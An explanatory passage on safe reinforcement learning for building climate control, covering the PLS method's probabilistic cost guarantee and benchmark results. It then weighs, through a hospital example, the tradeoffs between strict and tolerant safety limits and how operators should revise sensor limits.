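Here M is the number of candidate target pairs, j is the number of the current test, Δ is the accepted probability of failure, and π is the usual constant. With 100 candidates and Δ = 0.05, α is about 5 at the tenth test. If the limit is 20 and the predicted cost is 12, a standard deviation of 1.5 gives an acceptable upper bound of 19.6, but a standard deviation of 2 raises the bound to about 22, which exceeds the limit.

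PLS also assumes a maximum rate at which cost can change as the targets change. Suppose a tested pair has an upper bound of 15 on its cost, and cost can rise by at most 2 for each unit of distance between targets. Every pair within 2.5 units is then safe to try. PLS expands the safe set in this way until little uncertainty remains, then searches it for the highest return.

Wachi and colleagues prove that, if the statistical model is accurate, every pair of targets PLS tries keeps the expected cost within the limit with probability at least 1 − Δ. They compared PLS with six other methods on nine simulated tasks, and only PLS had an average cost within the limit on all nine. On Ant-Circle, the same type of policy with ordinary targets had a cost 2.23 times the limit and a normalised return of 0.47. PLS reduced the cost to 0.77 times the limit and the return to 0.41. On Hopper, ordinary targets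 made the policy too cautious, and PLS raised the return from 0.68 to 0.83 while staying within the limit.

For the hospital's offices, PLS could adjust the targets for energy savings and overheated room-hours during the staged release. It suits the medicine store less well because its guarantee applies to an average. Wachi and colleagues also acknowledge that a few deployments may be unsafe when the statistical model is inaccurate.

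### When strictness or tolerance goes wrong

Strict compliance can mean giving up benefits. In the office example, allowing no overheated room-hours reduces the weekly saving from $850 to $400, a difference of $23,400 a year. The hospital might prevent more discomfort by spending that money on blinds or insulation.

Operators may also switch off a controller if an overly strict limit makes it too cautious to be useful. The facility managers in Luo and colleagues' project expected the agent to match the old controller within a few weeks, which left little time for a cautious start. Switching the agent off would lose the energy savings and might not reduce violations, because the old controller broke the sensor limits at a comparable rate.

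Tolerating a small overshoot is also risky, because after several months without visible harm, people may start to treat it as the new limit. If the hospital raises its limit by 10% every quarter because the plant has exceeded it again, the limit more than doubles in two years, even though no single increase looks large.

In the system Luo and colleagues studied, some sensor limits were so tight that both the agent and the old controller broke them, and the team worked with Trane to change the limits. The old controller's violations suggest that the limits were badly specified, since the buildings had operated that way before. But they could also mean that nobody had noticed a long-standing problem.

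The hospital can distinguish between these explanations by checking for harm before it changes the limit. If the logs show warm offices but staff report no discomfort, a higher limit may be reasonable. The staff should approve the change, since the violations affect them, and the hospital should record the reason and set a date to review it. For the medicine store, a lack of complaints doesn't show that a higher limit is safe, because patients can't tell that a medicine has lost its strength.
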